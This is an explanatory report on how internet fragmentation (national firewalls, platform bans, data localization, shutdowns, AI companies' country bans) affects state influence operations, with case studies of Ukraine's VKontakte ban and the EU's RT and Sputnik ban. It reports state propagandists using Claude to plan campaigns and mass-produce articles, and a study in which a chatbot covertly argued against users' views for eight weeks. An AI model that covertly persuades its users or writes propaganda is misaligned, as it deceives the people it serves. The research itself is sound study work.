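# National Internet Fragmentation and AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Effects on Propaganda, Detection and Incident Response

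## Internet fragmentation, influence operations and how they meet

Internet fragmentation is the division of the internet by technical, legal or commercial barriers, so that what people can reach or share depends on where they are. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion or politics that hides who is behind it or deceives people about its purpose. Fragmentation can hinder both influence operations and efforts to detect them. A government that blocks a foreign news site may cut off a propagandist, but also the researcher who would have caught them. Many operators now use AI models to write and translate, and the companies that make these models add another barrier by refusing to serve some countries.

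### How the internet comes apart

People disagree about how much the word "fragmentation" should cover. Kumar (2024) notes that some writers prefer "balkanisation" or "splinternet", and cites a 2016 World Economic Forum paper that applied the term very broadly, to any action taken to "impair seamless flow of data between Internet devices". Julien Nocetti's *A Splintered Internet?* (2024), a study for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, offers a more useful division into three types. Technical fragmentation breaks or limits the connection between one part of the network and the rest, for instance through rival protocols. Governmental fragmentation (Nocetti writes "(geo)political") results from state policies such as data localization, deliberate shutdowns and the exclusion of Chinese firms from telecoms infrastructure. Commercial fragmentation results from protectionism, proprietary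 software and large platforms that keep users and their data inside their own systems. The types overlap in practice. A shutdown is a political decision with a technical result, and an AI company's ban on use in a particular country is a commercial decision often made for reasons of national interest.

A national firewall is a standing system of filters. The equipment sits where domestic networks connect to foreign ones, or inside internet providers. It compares traffic with lists of forbidden addresses, names or keywords, and drops or slows whatever matches. Users see an error message or a page that never finishes loading. Many get around the filter with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another place, and the censors then try to find and block the VPNs. In *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, a collection of essays introduced by Feldstein (2025), Irene Poetranto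 shows that Indonesian providers block content by different technical means, which harm free expression differently.

A platform ban does not need such machinery, because private companies carry it out. Once a legislature, regulator or court names a service, internet providers block its address, app stores remove its app, and broadcasters and hosting firms stop carrying it. Sometimes the law lets the owner avoid the ban by selling the service. Enforcement is usually patchy because each company complies differently, and the banned service can register a new address within hours.

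Data localization rules govern where records are stored, not what users see. Some require a copy to be kept in the country, some forbid export, and others allow export only with permission. In the same Carnegie collection, Lillian Nalwoga counts such rules in nine of the sixteen African countries with active subscriptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service. Starlink's uplink stations are outside the continent, so in theory every session breaks these rules. For studying influence operations, the important records are routine ones that show who opened an account, from what address and with which card.

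A full shutdown is the bluntest of these barriers. The government orders telecoms operators to stop carrying traffic, and they switch off mobile data or withdraw the routing information that other networks use to reach the country. Even then, some connections usually survive. A domestic network may stay up for banks and state media, and favoured officials may keep a line abroad. Journalists are affected early. *Protecting an Open Internet*, from the news and technology research centre CNTI, warns that blocks and shutdowns disrupt reporting and narrow access to information, especially from online-only outlets.

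All of these measures target what happens on a state's own territory. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler argues that states now also use fragmentation "to make others' gardens worse", a phrase quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Fidler (2025), in *A New Chapter in Internet Fragmentation*, gives varied examples. US export controls on chips could hold back AI services inside China. Sanctions keep Iranians from cloud services that would make their internet faster and safer. Houthi rebels appear to have severed cables in the Red Sea. Investors who pass over Africa when they lay undersea cables leave it badly connected, and states contest the international rules on cybercrime. UNH Law's *Internet Fragmentation’s Outward Turn*, a summary of Fidler's longer article, describes the change as a move from protectionism towards subversion, with a higher risk of conflict.

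The category is perhaps too broad. It includes both cables that nobody built and cables that somebody cut, which obscures whether the fragmentation was intentional. But two of Fidler's examples bear directly on influence operations: export controls and sanctions can determine which AI tools an operator has, and disputes over cybercrime law can determine whether police in one country get evidence from another.

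### An operation and the response to it

An influence operation has five steps. In *planning*, the operators choose an audience, a theme and a time. In *production*, they write, translate and make images or video. They then need *accounts*, which here include fake personas, websites and hired influencers. *Distribution* puts the material in front of people, and the *audience* reads it, ignores it or passes it on.

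Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that has spread invented stories about Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, is a good example of the later steps. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University describes "narrative laundering". The operators make up a story and place it somewhere online. Influencers working for them then spread it in communities that want to believe it. Eventually, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. In one invented story, Zelenskyy bought a Bugatti, and in another, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

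The response to an influence operation also has stages: *detection*, *attribution*, *removal*, *warning* and *sanction*. The order varies, and platforms often remove accounts well before anyone can say who ran them.

Detection means noticing that accounts, sites or texts belong to an operation, and it depends on data. Akin Unver, in the Carnegie collection, lists platforms' restrictions on data access among the obstacles to the framework that Western governments use to analyse foreign manipulation. In autumn 2026, a claim spread that Ukrainian strikes on the technology company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. Renée DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the evidence did not show this and that shrinking data access made the claim harder to check. AI companies have a newer source of data. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations points out that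 they can see operators debug code, draft promotional material and write performance reviews that boast of their campaigns, none of which a social media platform would see.

Attribution means establishing who runs an operation, using several kinds of evidence. The framework in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* combines technical evidence (such as servers and domain registrations), behavioural evidence (how accounts post and copy one another) and contextual evidence (whose interests the stories serve), and assigns a level of confidence to the result. Platforms, hosts and AI companies carry out removals. Warnings go to the public, the people targeted or other companies. Sanctions range from frozen assets to criminal charges, and include banning an outlet, which adds to internet fragmentation.

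The table lists where each barrier can act on the two chains. Showing that it does requires evidence in each case.

| Barrier | On the operation | On the response |
|---|---|---|
| National firewall | Distribution and audience: keeps foreign material from people inside, while operators with state permission reach out through it | Detection: outsiders see less of domestic platforms. Warning: foreign alerts may not get in |
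| Platform ban | Accounts and distribution: closes a ready-made channel, though the audience may follow the operator elsewhere | Sanction: the ban can itself be the penalty. Detection: harder if the audience moves to places that few researchers watch |
| Data localization | Accounts: may make it dearer to run them from abroad | Attribution: keeps login and payment records near one country's police and away from everyone else's |
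| Full shutdown | Production to audience: stops everyone without an exempted line | Detection: accounts that fall silent may betray their location. Warning: cannot reach those cut off |
| Country ban by an AI company | Planning and production: takes away a tool, unless the operator has a VPN or a downloadable model | Detection: the company loses sight of operators who go elsewhere |

### What AI changes

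DiResta's October analysis, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), argues that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns move public opinion. Its opening examples belong to the first two steps of the chain. Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles in bulk.

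The quality of a fake account's writing affects how easily it is detected as well as how well it persuades. In a conversation on the website of Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta recalls that older fake accounts could be identified by their spam, copied text and misused slang. A language model can write in the idiom of a particular community, and an account run by an AI agent can sustain an argument.

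*Generative propaganda* examined a real influence campaign by comparing DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more articles on a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the researchers showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. They told PsyPost that readers found the AI-aided articles as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The study covered only one campaign, so the results may not hold for others.

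*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner test of the text itself, but it is now dated. The researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three articles on each of the same topics. They prompted the model with a sentence or two from the original article and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects. Each topic had one central claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Each respondent rated the claims for four topics without reading anything, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims.

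Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When the researchers removed the two GPT-3 articles that failed to make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was not statistically different from the original. When they also improved the instructions to GPT-3 and kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so these figures surely understate how persuasive machine-written propaganda can be.

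These estimates may well overstate the effect of propaganda in the world, because the respondents had agreed to read whatever the researchers put in front of them. The newest follow-up, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), addresses this problem. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of those users had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

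The stealth campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly income of $1,500, that equals a shift of about 1 percentage point for the stealth campaign and 21 for the open conversation. The stealth campaign had little effect because the assistant had too few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen any mention of it, and the share reached only 60% after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

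That experiment involved no foreign state or fake accounts, and basic income is a less heated issue than a war or an election. Still, the result suggests that persuasive text is now easy to produce but willing readers are still hard to find. If the same is true of influence operations, distribution is the step that limits them, and firewalls and platform bans act at that step. These barriers can deny a foreign operator an audience, but they can also give a domestic government an audience that hears nobody else.

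### Measuring an effect

*Disinformation*, in which the British research centre CREST draws lessons from the 2024 elections, reports little direct evidence that influence operations have effects, and adds that researchers have hardly studied them in conflicts. Effects are hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide what to count.

In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, explain that Storm-1516 rarely tries to change beliefs and tries instead to change what people talk about. To measure this, they tracked 11 of its stories about Zelenskyy on X, choosing ones with distinctive words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and a yacht together before the yacht story appeared, so any jump in posts with both words came from the operation. In the week after its release, a story made up on average about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy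 on the platform. That is a large share for an invented story, although the count includes posts that mock the story as well as posts that spread it, and the analysis did not test the role of AI.

The Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020, offers a rougher measure that works without such data. It sorts operations by how far they have travelled:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
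2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

A network of a thousand fake accounts that only follow one another stays in the first category, however much it posts, while a single forged letter reaches the fifth if a minister quotes it in parliament. The scale measures how far an operation spreads but does not measure whether people believe it. The ranking also depends on what investigators can see, so an operation behind a firewall may rank low because few of them can observe it.

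To learn what a *block* did, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that got the block with the change over the same period in a similar place that did not:

effect = (blocked place after − blocked place before) − (comparison place after − comparison place before)

Suppose country A blocks a foreign social network in June and its neighbour B does not. Researchers count the weekly posts per 1,000 users that repeat a foreign operation's slogans.

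| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (blocks) | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| Country B (does not) | 36 | 30 | −6 |
| Difference | | | −12 |

The better estimate of the block's effect is a fall of 12, because the slogans were also becoming less common in B. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 18 because it does not account for that decline.

The estimate assumes that the count in A would also have fallen by 6 without the block. Researchers can support this assumption, but not prove it, by showing that the counts in the two countries rose and fell together in the months before June. The assumption fails if something else happened in A at the same time, such as an invasion. It also fails if people in A had been supplying B with posts, because the block then lowers the count in both countries and makes the estimate too small. If the researchers count posts only on the blocked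 network, they will mistake users who carry the same slogans to another app for users who gave them up.

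## Ukraine's block of VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine blocked VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network that resembles Facebook. The ban is useful to researchers because it took effect on only one side of a boundary, so they can compare the two sides. It predates generative AI, so any conclusions they draw from it about AI-written propaganda are inferences.

President Petro Poroshenko's decree of 15 May sanctioned 468 Russian companies and ordered internet providers to block VK, the rival network Odnoklassniki, the email service Mail.ru and the search engine Yandex. Mail.ru Group, which owned both networks, had 25 million Ukrainian users by its own count, more than half the population, with 16 million on VK and about 10 million on Odnoklassniki (The Moscow Times, 2017). *Ban of Russian Social Media in Ukraine* (Zenin, 2023) cites data from the research firm Gemius, which counted 12.9 million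 visitors to VK and 5.5 million to Odnoklassniki in April 2017.

Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014 and had already blocked dozens of Russian television channels. In a message on his own VK and Odnoklassniki pages, Poroshenko called the new measure an answer to "hybrid warfare". Officials said that Russian intelligence used the networks to spread propaganda and collect Ukrainians' personal data. They could point out that VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had sold it in 2014 under pressure from the Russian government, and that its new owners included Alisher Usmanov, an oligarch close to Vladimir Putin.

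The block was relatively soft. Ukrainians could legally bypass it with a VPN, and providers took days or weeks to carry it out. In a brief for the advocacy group Freedom House, *Should Ukraine Drop Sanctions against Russian Tech Companies?*, Kyryliuk points out that the decree set no clear penalty for providers that ignored it. When a Ukrainian digital-rights group later tested 70 providers, 50 were blocking more than half of the listed sites.

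### Crimea as the comparison

Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, so Ukrainian providers could not enforce the ban there. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) used this as a natural experiment, comparing VK users on the Ukrainian mainland up to 50 km north of Crimea, whom the ban affected, with similar users in Crimea, whom it did not. It measured activity by the number of posts users made on their own VK walls. Before the ban, activity in the two groups had followed a similar trend, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires. The timing of the ban also surprised ordinary users, so few could have changed their habits in advance.

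Golovchenko reports on The Journal of Politics Blog (2021) that at least 90% of users in the blocked strip were still logging on a month or more after the ban. But they posted far less than they would have without the ban, judging by the trend in Crimea.

He thinks most of them got in through VPNs, though some may not have needed one because providers complied unevenly. The 90% is also hard to reconcile with Gemius's national figures, which show VK's visitors falling by almost half, to 6.9 million, by June. Account holders near Crimea may have been keener to use the site than the average visitor, or Gemius may have missed some people on VPNs. Both sources show that use of the site fell while access remained possible.

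The comparison may understate the effect, since many Crimeans presumably had friends on the mainland and may have posted less once those friends stopped posting.

### Inconvenience

Golovchenko found that Ukraine's ban on VKontakte cut posting among pro-Russian users at least as much as among pro-Ukrainian ones. He was testing for the risk that a government's supporters obey a ban while its opponents install VPNs, which would give the opponents a larger share of the conversation. A University of Chicago summary, *Fighting propaganda with censorship* (2022), adds that he found the same pattern when he compared people with many social ties to Russia and people with few.

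He argues that the block made VK inconvenient to use, without persuading anyone that it was dangerous or making it unreachable. Switching on a VPN added a few seconds to each login, which was enough to make another app more attractive to people who mostly wanted music, jokes and news of friends, including pro-Russian users.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Between April and June 2017, Odnoklassniki lost 80% of its visitors, while VK lost 47%. Odnoklassniki's users were older, and *Under the Conditions of Non-Agenda Ownership* (2019), a study of social media in Ukraine's 2019 election, reports that many of them failed to get past the block. A poll that Zenin cites found 60% of respondents against the ban and 15% for it. People evidently disliked the ban but left the sites anyway.

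Inconvenience only partly explains VK's decline in Ukraine. In September 2020, VK offered an app that worked there without a VPN. If slow logins alone had kept people away, many should have returned, but the app did not reach the country's top 25 in 2021 or 2022. Zenin suggests two reasons: people had little use for a social network their friends had left, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council had warned that anyone who used the app would go on a list. Inconvenience probably started the decline, which then continued mainly because users' friends had left and partly because people were afraid.

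Golovchenko expects a ban to disrupt a platform if it meets at least three conditions:

1. It actually slows people's access to the site.
2. Users can switch to a similar service that remains open.
3. The public already knows the banned service well.

The second condition was easy to meet, since Facebook was available and gained about 2.2 million Ukrainian visitors between April and June 2017. By March 2019, half of Ukrainian adults used Facebook and 10% used VK. The third condition is presumably there because banning an obscure site advertises it, but Ukrainians already knew about VK.

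These are conditions for getting users to leave a platform, which is a narrower goal than reducing propaganda. Propagandists can also use the open alternative that draws users away from the banned site.

### The people who stayed

*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, a longer study by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko, examined what happened to VK's remaining Ukrainian users. It analysed 315,697 active profiles between May 2016 and June 2018, covering the whole country, including Crimea and the occupied parts of the Donbas. It used a clustering algorithm to identify "ideological" posts by their wording. The study is a chapter of Bay, Bertolin and colleagues' *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges* (2019), a volume from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom).

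| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Average posts per day, all profiles | 80,388 | 37,688 |
| Users who were posting | 291,946 | 92,622 |
| Average friends, typical user | 195 | 217 |
| Average friends, ideological user | 197 | 501 |
| Posts per day, ideological user | 4 | 1.6 |
| Ideological share of sampled posts | 4.07% | 5.14% |
| Pro-Russian propaganda as a share of ideological posts | 25.6% | 31.8% |

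Posting fell by 53% overall. Since activity in the occupied areas hardly changed, the fall where the ban applied must have been somewhat larger. The number of users who posted fell by about two-thirds over the whole period. This does not contradict Golovchenko's 90%, because the StratCom study counts anyone who stopped posting as having left, even if that person still logged in every day to read.

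The worrying findings are in the lower rows of the table. Dek and colleagues concluded that law-abiding, pro-Ukrainian users had been among the first to leave, and that this left an echo chamber which "potentially increases the risk of radicalisation". Others were less cautious. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* reported that the remaining users had become "radicalized". Kyryliuk reported a 122% increase in ideological posts, but the study had found 1.22 times as many, an increase of 22% between two samples of about 300,000 posts each.

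The study's figures allow a rough test of whether the remaining users became more extreme or the moderate ones simply left. The ideological share of posts rose by a factor of 1.26, but total posting fell to 0.47 of its earlier level, so the volume of ideological posts fell by roughly 40%, to about 0.59 of what it had been. The same calculation for pro-Russian propaganda gives a fall of about a quarter. Because the samples contained only posts longer than 140 characters, these estimates assume that long posts declined at the same rate as short ones. Pro-Russian material made up a larger share of a much smaller number of posts, as one would expect if other users had left.

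Geography probably also explains part of the shift. Posts from the occupied areas, where no ban applied, grew from 9% of the sample to 20%. That alone could make the average post more pro-Russian, even if no one changed their views. "Ideological" is also a loose label, because the category includes religious posts and ordinary Ukrainian news.

The most political users cut their posting by 62%, compared with 55% for typical users, but they were much more likely to stay. Of 467 accounts that had posted ideological material before the ban, the chapter says in one place that 39 stopped posting and in another that 103 did. Even the higher number is only 22%, far below the two-thirds of all users who stopped.

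The growth in friendships among ideological users is the one result that departures cannot easily explain. The small rise among typical users could come entirely from poorly connected people leaving. But even if all 103 ideological users who stopped had no friends, their departure would have raised the group's average only from 197 to about 253, far below 501. If the averages of 197 and 501 describe the same group of accounts, the users who stayed must have added many friends. Some of that growth would happen on any social network over two years, and having more friends does not mean holding more extreme opinions. Still, the study gives some reason to worry that a denser network of committed users could spread propaganda more efficiently.

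The claim that pro-Ukrainian users left first should also be treated with caution. Only eight of the 39 pro-Ukrainian groups checked in the chapter were still active, but just seven had clearly gone quiet after the ban. Four had stopped before it, and 20 others had disappeared or changed subject at times the chapter does not give. Golovchenko found no such imbalance near Crimea. Both findings could be right if attitudes had little effect on how much people posted at first, but more effect later on who quit altogether.

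On balance, these figures show selective departure much more clearly than radicalization. To show radicalization, researchers would have to follow the same people's posts through the ban and compare them with posts by similar people in the occupied areas, which the StratCom study did not do.

### Posting, reading and believing

Wall posts are a good measure of activity on a platform but a poor measure of how much propaganda people see, because someone can log in through a VPN and read it without posting. Dek and colleagues counted views of posts in 620 ideological groups and found that they fell by 19.4%, then recovered by the spring of 2018. VK's counter includes viewers in every country, so the recovery may have come entirely from viewers outside Ukraine.

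The ban's effect on what Ukrainians believed is harder to establish. Zenin found no open research on whether the ban changed the effect of disinformation on Ukrainians, and interviewed five experts instead. They generally agreed that less disinformation entered Ukraine. Several also thought that some had moved to pro-Russian Ukrainian television or junk websites, and a former official said that Russia had shifted its budgets from VK to Telegram. These are informed opinions, some from people who had worked on the government's response, but nobody has measured the shift.

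The ban also hindered investigators. Coynash (2017), writing two days after the decree, warned that the blocked sites often held evidence of Russia's military role in eastern Ukraine, which Moscow denied. Bellingcat, for example, had traced the route of a Buk missile launcher into eastern Ukraine partly from what soldiers and civilians shared online. Researchers who were abroad or had a VPN could still read VK, so investigators more likely lost tips from ordinary Ukrainians who might have noticed something there and passed it on. Dek and colleagues thought the ban would help the authorities by leaving them fewer accounts to search for people at risk of radicalization. Kyryliuk thought it hindered the authorities, because scattering users across other platforms made it harder to monitor what they read.

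Yevhen Fedchenko, one of Zenin's experts, said that the ban gave Ukrainians time to adapt. Russia had lost a universal platform and had to replace it with thousands of separate websites, and he expected each new ban to make rebuilding slower and more expensive. That was reasonable in 2017, because filling thousands of websites took many writers. A language model now does most of that work for very little money, so a block today probably gives people less time to adapt than the VK ban did. But a slow login still puts people off, no matter who or what wrote the posts, and a model cannot replace the friends who made VK worth visiting.

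The evidence is less settled on whether audiences move to other sources of propaganda after a ban. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) found that commenters moved to other pro-Kremlin channels after the 2022 bans, but *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) found that other suppliers of propaganda did not fill the gap on Twitter.

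## The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

The European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik took effect on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's block of VKontakte had closed a whole social network, and people stayed away partly because their friends had left. The EU removed only two publishers, so anyone who missed RT could look for something similar on the same platforms. The ban is therefore a good test of whether propaganda simply moves to other suppliers. Like the research on VKontakte, the main studies cover a period before ChatGPT appeared.

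### What the ban requires

The Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, wrote the ban into its economic sanctions against Russia. "Operators" may not broadcast any content from the listed outlets, or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider, video platform or app. The Council's announcement, carried by IEU Monitoring (2022), named Sputnik and five RT channels (English, UK, Germany, France and Spanish). The EU had added eleven more outlets by June 2023, according to *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the EU*, by the Dublin think tank IIEA. *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, records another eight from February 2025.

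Everyone who might carry the banned content must comply with the ban, which no single agency enforces. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the European Commission interprets this duty broadly, applying it to search engines, social media and hosting companies as well as internet providers. They must also block any new web address that a banned outlet sets up. A European satellite company may not sell capacity that would carry RT to viewers outside the EU. Journalists may still show extracts to inform their audience of what the outlets are saying.

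In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) that the ban also applies to private individuals. German prosecutors accuse three people of posting RT Germany videos on a free blog on four occasions in 2023. Readers had donated about €60,000 to the site over 16 months. A court in Saarbrücken asked whether the three counted as operators, since the Commission's guidance had defined an operator as someone engaged in a commercial or professional activity. The Court ruled that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available, whether or not they are paid. Under German law the offence carries three months to five years in prison. The Saarbrücken court still has to decide whether the three are guilty.

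### Blocking a site and withholding an account

Internet providers and platforms carry out the ban in different ways. When someone types rt.com, their device requests the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver. Most providers in the EU block a site by making their own resolvers return an error, as if the site did not exist. The site stays online, and anyone whose phone, router or browser uses another company's resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, reaches it as usual. Some of these people do not know they are getting around a block, because the manufacturer chose the resolver.

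A platform holds the content, so it can hide an account from users in some countries and show it to everyone else. Twitter (now X) estimated users' locations from their IP addresses, nearby wireless networks and phone masts, and according to Caesmann and colleagues, a simple VPN could not get around this. After the ban, users in the EU mentioned RT and Sputnik less than half as often as before. In Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where Twitter still showed the accounts, mentions rose by about a third.

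Other platforms were less consistent. In *A platform policy implementation audit of actions against Russia's state-controlled media*, Glazunova, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) looked for 13 RT and Sputnik accounts on six platforms in May 2022. They browsed from ten countries, using a VPN for seven of them. YouTube had removed the outlets everywhere. Facebook hid their pages in four EU countries (Germany, Hungary, Poland and Spain) but not in a fifth, Lithuania. Instagram, which has the same owner as Facebook, hid them in all five. Where Instagram still showed RT's German account, the account's stories led to a copy of the RT website at a new address.

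Blocking by internet providers has been weaker still. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Holding the line* (2025) tested 58 web domains belonging to 26 banned outlets through the three largest providers in each of six countries. The providers blocked access in 247 of 1,044 tests, or 24%.

| Country | Domains blocked, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 by each provider |
| France | 14 to 28 by each provider |
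| Italy | More than two-thirds by one provider, none by the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 by the strictest provider |
| Poland | Fewer than 10 by each provider |
| Slovakia | None |

Nine of the 18 providers blocked rt.com, the best-known address, and only one blocked sputnikglobe.com. Blocking was inconsistent partly because the EU's sanctions name outlets but not their web addresses, so each provider or national regulator has to compile its own list. Slovakia also had a legal problem. Its security agency had blocked some pro-Russian sites under a national cybersecurity law, but that power lapsed at the end of September 2022 and parliament did not renew it. EU regulations bind companies directly, so Slovak providers were still breaking the ban, but there was no longer a national mandate to make them comply.

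Some requests got through even when a provider blocked the site. ISD sent five requests for the Russian news site lenta.ru through one German provider without specifying a resolver. The provider's own resolvers handled three and blocked them. The other two went to a resolver owned by a Russian internet company, which returned the site's address.

Stricter blocking was not associated with smaller audiences. Five of the banned domains each drew more than 50,000 visitors a month from Germany, where providers blocked the most, while none drew more than 30,000 from Italy. These figures are estimates from a traffic-analysis tool, and they do not show how many people in Germany would have visited without the blocks. Language probably explains much of the difference between the two countries, since RT publishes in German but not in Italian.

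By 2025 the platforms were enforcing the ban better than the providers. X withheld most of the banned outlets' official accounts in the EU but still showed those of 11 outlets, including Sputnik India. ISD also found about 49,100 posts on X in May 2025 that linked to banned domains, most of them in German or French. Some came from anonymous accounts that only reposted RT articles and had few followers. Some AI chatbots also cite banned outlets, so people can now encounter them without visiting their sites or accounts.

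### Twitter in the first two weeks

The fullest evidence of the ban's effects comes from Twitter. Caesmann and colleagues compared users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy with users in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the ban did not apply. They collected 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 people, posted between 22 February and 15 March 2022. They could not extend this period much further because the United Kingdom imposed its own ban on 18 March, so its users could no longer serve as a comparison group.

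GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, labelled each tweet as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia. Its instructions defined pro-Russian content as anything that supports, justifies or aligns with Russian interests in the war. The label therefore covers sincere opinions as well as propaganda, whether or not the tweet is true. As a check, the researchers also scored how closely the wording of each tweet resembled that of Russian officials rather than Ukrainian ones, and their main findings held.

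The basic method is the difference-in-differences comparison described earlier, adapted to counts that are mostly zero:

expected pro-Russian tweets = exp(β × EU × after ban + user effect + day effect + controls)

"EU" equals 1 for users in the EU and "after ban" equals 1 once the ban began. Both are otherwise 0, so β measures only the change for EU users after the ban started. The user effect absorbs each person's usual habits, and the day effect absorbs events that affected everyone, such as a battle. The controls allow for different reactions after 2 March among people who were already pro-Russian and in regions that traded more with Russia. The estimate of β was −0.146, and since exp(−0.146) is about 0.864, this means pro-Russian tweets fell by 13.6%.

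| EU users | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All | Pro-Russian tweets | −13.6% |
| All | Pro-Russian tweets on days when the user tweeted about the war | −11.0% |
| All | Pro-Russian tweets that did not cite RT or Sputnik | −13.1% |
| All | All tweets about the war | −6.7% |
| Connected to the outlets | Pro-Russian tweets, beyond the change among unconnected users | −21.7% |
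| Frequent pro-Russian posters | Pro-Russian tweets | −14.5% |

These figures come from the June 2026 version of the paper. The September 2025 version, by Caesmann and colleagues, reported a fall of 10.9% per active user day, which corresponds to the second row. The change was small in absolute terms. EU users who ever posted a pro-Russian tweet averaged 0.21 a day before the ban, so the fall was roughly one tweet per user every five weeks.

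Europeans may have had other reasons to turn against Russia in those two weeks, such as the arrival of Ukrainian refugees. The researchers therefore looked separately at "connected" users, who had interacted with RT or Sputnik before the ban or with someone who had. They calculated how much more connected users changed than unconnected users in the EU, then subtracted the same difference for users outside the EU. This method cancels out a change of mood across the whole EU, and it still showed a fall of 21.7%. The researchers also found no sign of an effect when they repeated the analysis with a false start date five days before the ban, and no systematic change in anti-Russian tweets.

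The result for connected users depends heavily on France. Without French users, the coefficient shrinks from −0.245 to −0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. RT may also have put more effort into audiences it could still reach. If that made British and Swiss users, the comparison group, more pro-Russian, the estimate would exaggerate the fall in the EU.

The researchers examined whether others filled the gap left by the ban. People who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban were well placed to do so, but they posted 14.5% less. The most active posters did not receive more likes, replies or retweets per pro-Russian tweet. TASS, Russia's state news agency, did not visibly increase its pro-Russian output, though the figures are too imprecise to rule out a small change.

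Direct citations of RT and Sputnik fell by 68%, but only 356 users had ever posted any, so this drop hardly affected the total. Nearly all the decline came from tweets that anyone was still free to write. Caesmann and colleagues think that RT and Sputnik had set the agenda for other pro-Russian users by giving them stories to retell and showing which ones the Kremlin approved of. Before the ban, 8.1% of EU users' war tweets touched on one of the outlets' five main topics of the day. Afterwards the share fell by about a sixth relative to users elsewhere, although people wrote about just as many topics as before.

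If that explanation is right, a similar ban would probably achieve less today, because users could get their material from a language model. But they could not learn Moscow's current line from a model without access to recent news.

The findings have also changed considerably since the first version. In June 2024, Caesmann and colleagues reported that the effect had faded within two weeks and that other suppliers of propaganda may have become more active. That version measured the average slant of English-language tweets only, whereas the latest counts pro-Russian tweets in a different sample. The latest version is more thorough, and its daily estimates stay below zero on most days of the two weeks. Still, the conclusion about substitution reversed between drafts, so it deserves less confidence than the fall itself, which appears in every version.

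### Where the audience went

On 11 March 2022, YouTube announced that it would block Russian state media worldwide, which went further than EU law required. Golovchenko and colleagues collected more than 12 million comments from 40 Russian-language channels, covering the 40 days before and after the ban. Ten of the channels were banned, ten were pro-Kremlin channels that stayed up, ten were critical of the Kremlin and ten were entertainment channels.

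On the banned channels, daily comments dropped from 12,517 in the ten days before the ban to 23 in the ten days after it. On pro-Kremlin channels that were not banned, they rose from 1,199 to 2,513. The 1,199 figure is from early February, before the invasion, so some of the rise may reflect interest in the war. But the increase was sudden and came around the date of the ban. People who had commented on the banned channels also more than doubled their comments on the remaining pro-Kremlin channels, but became only slightly more active on channels critical of the Kremlin.

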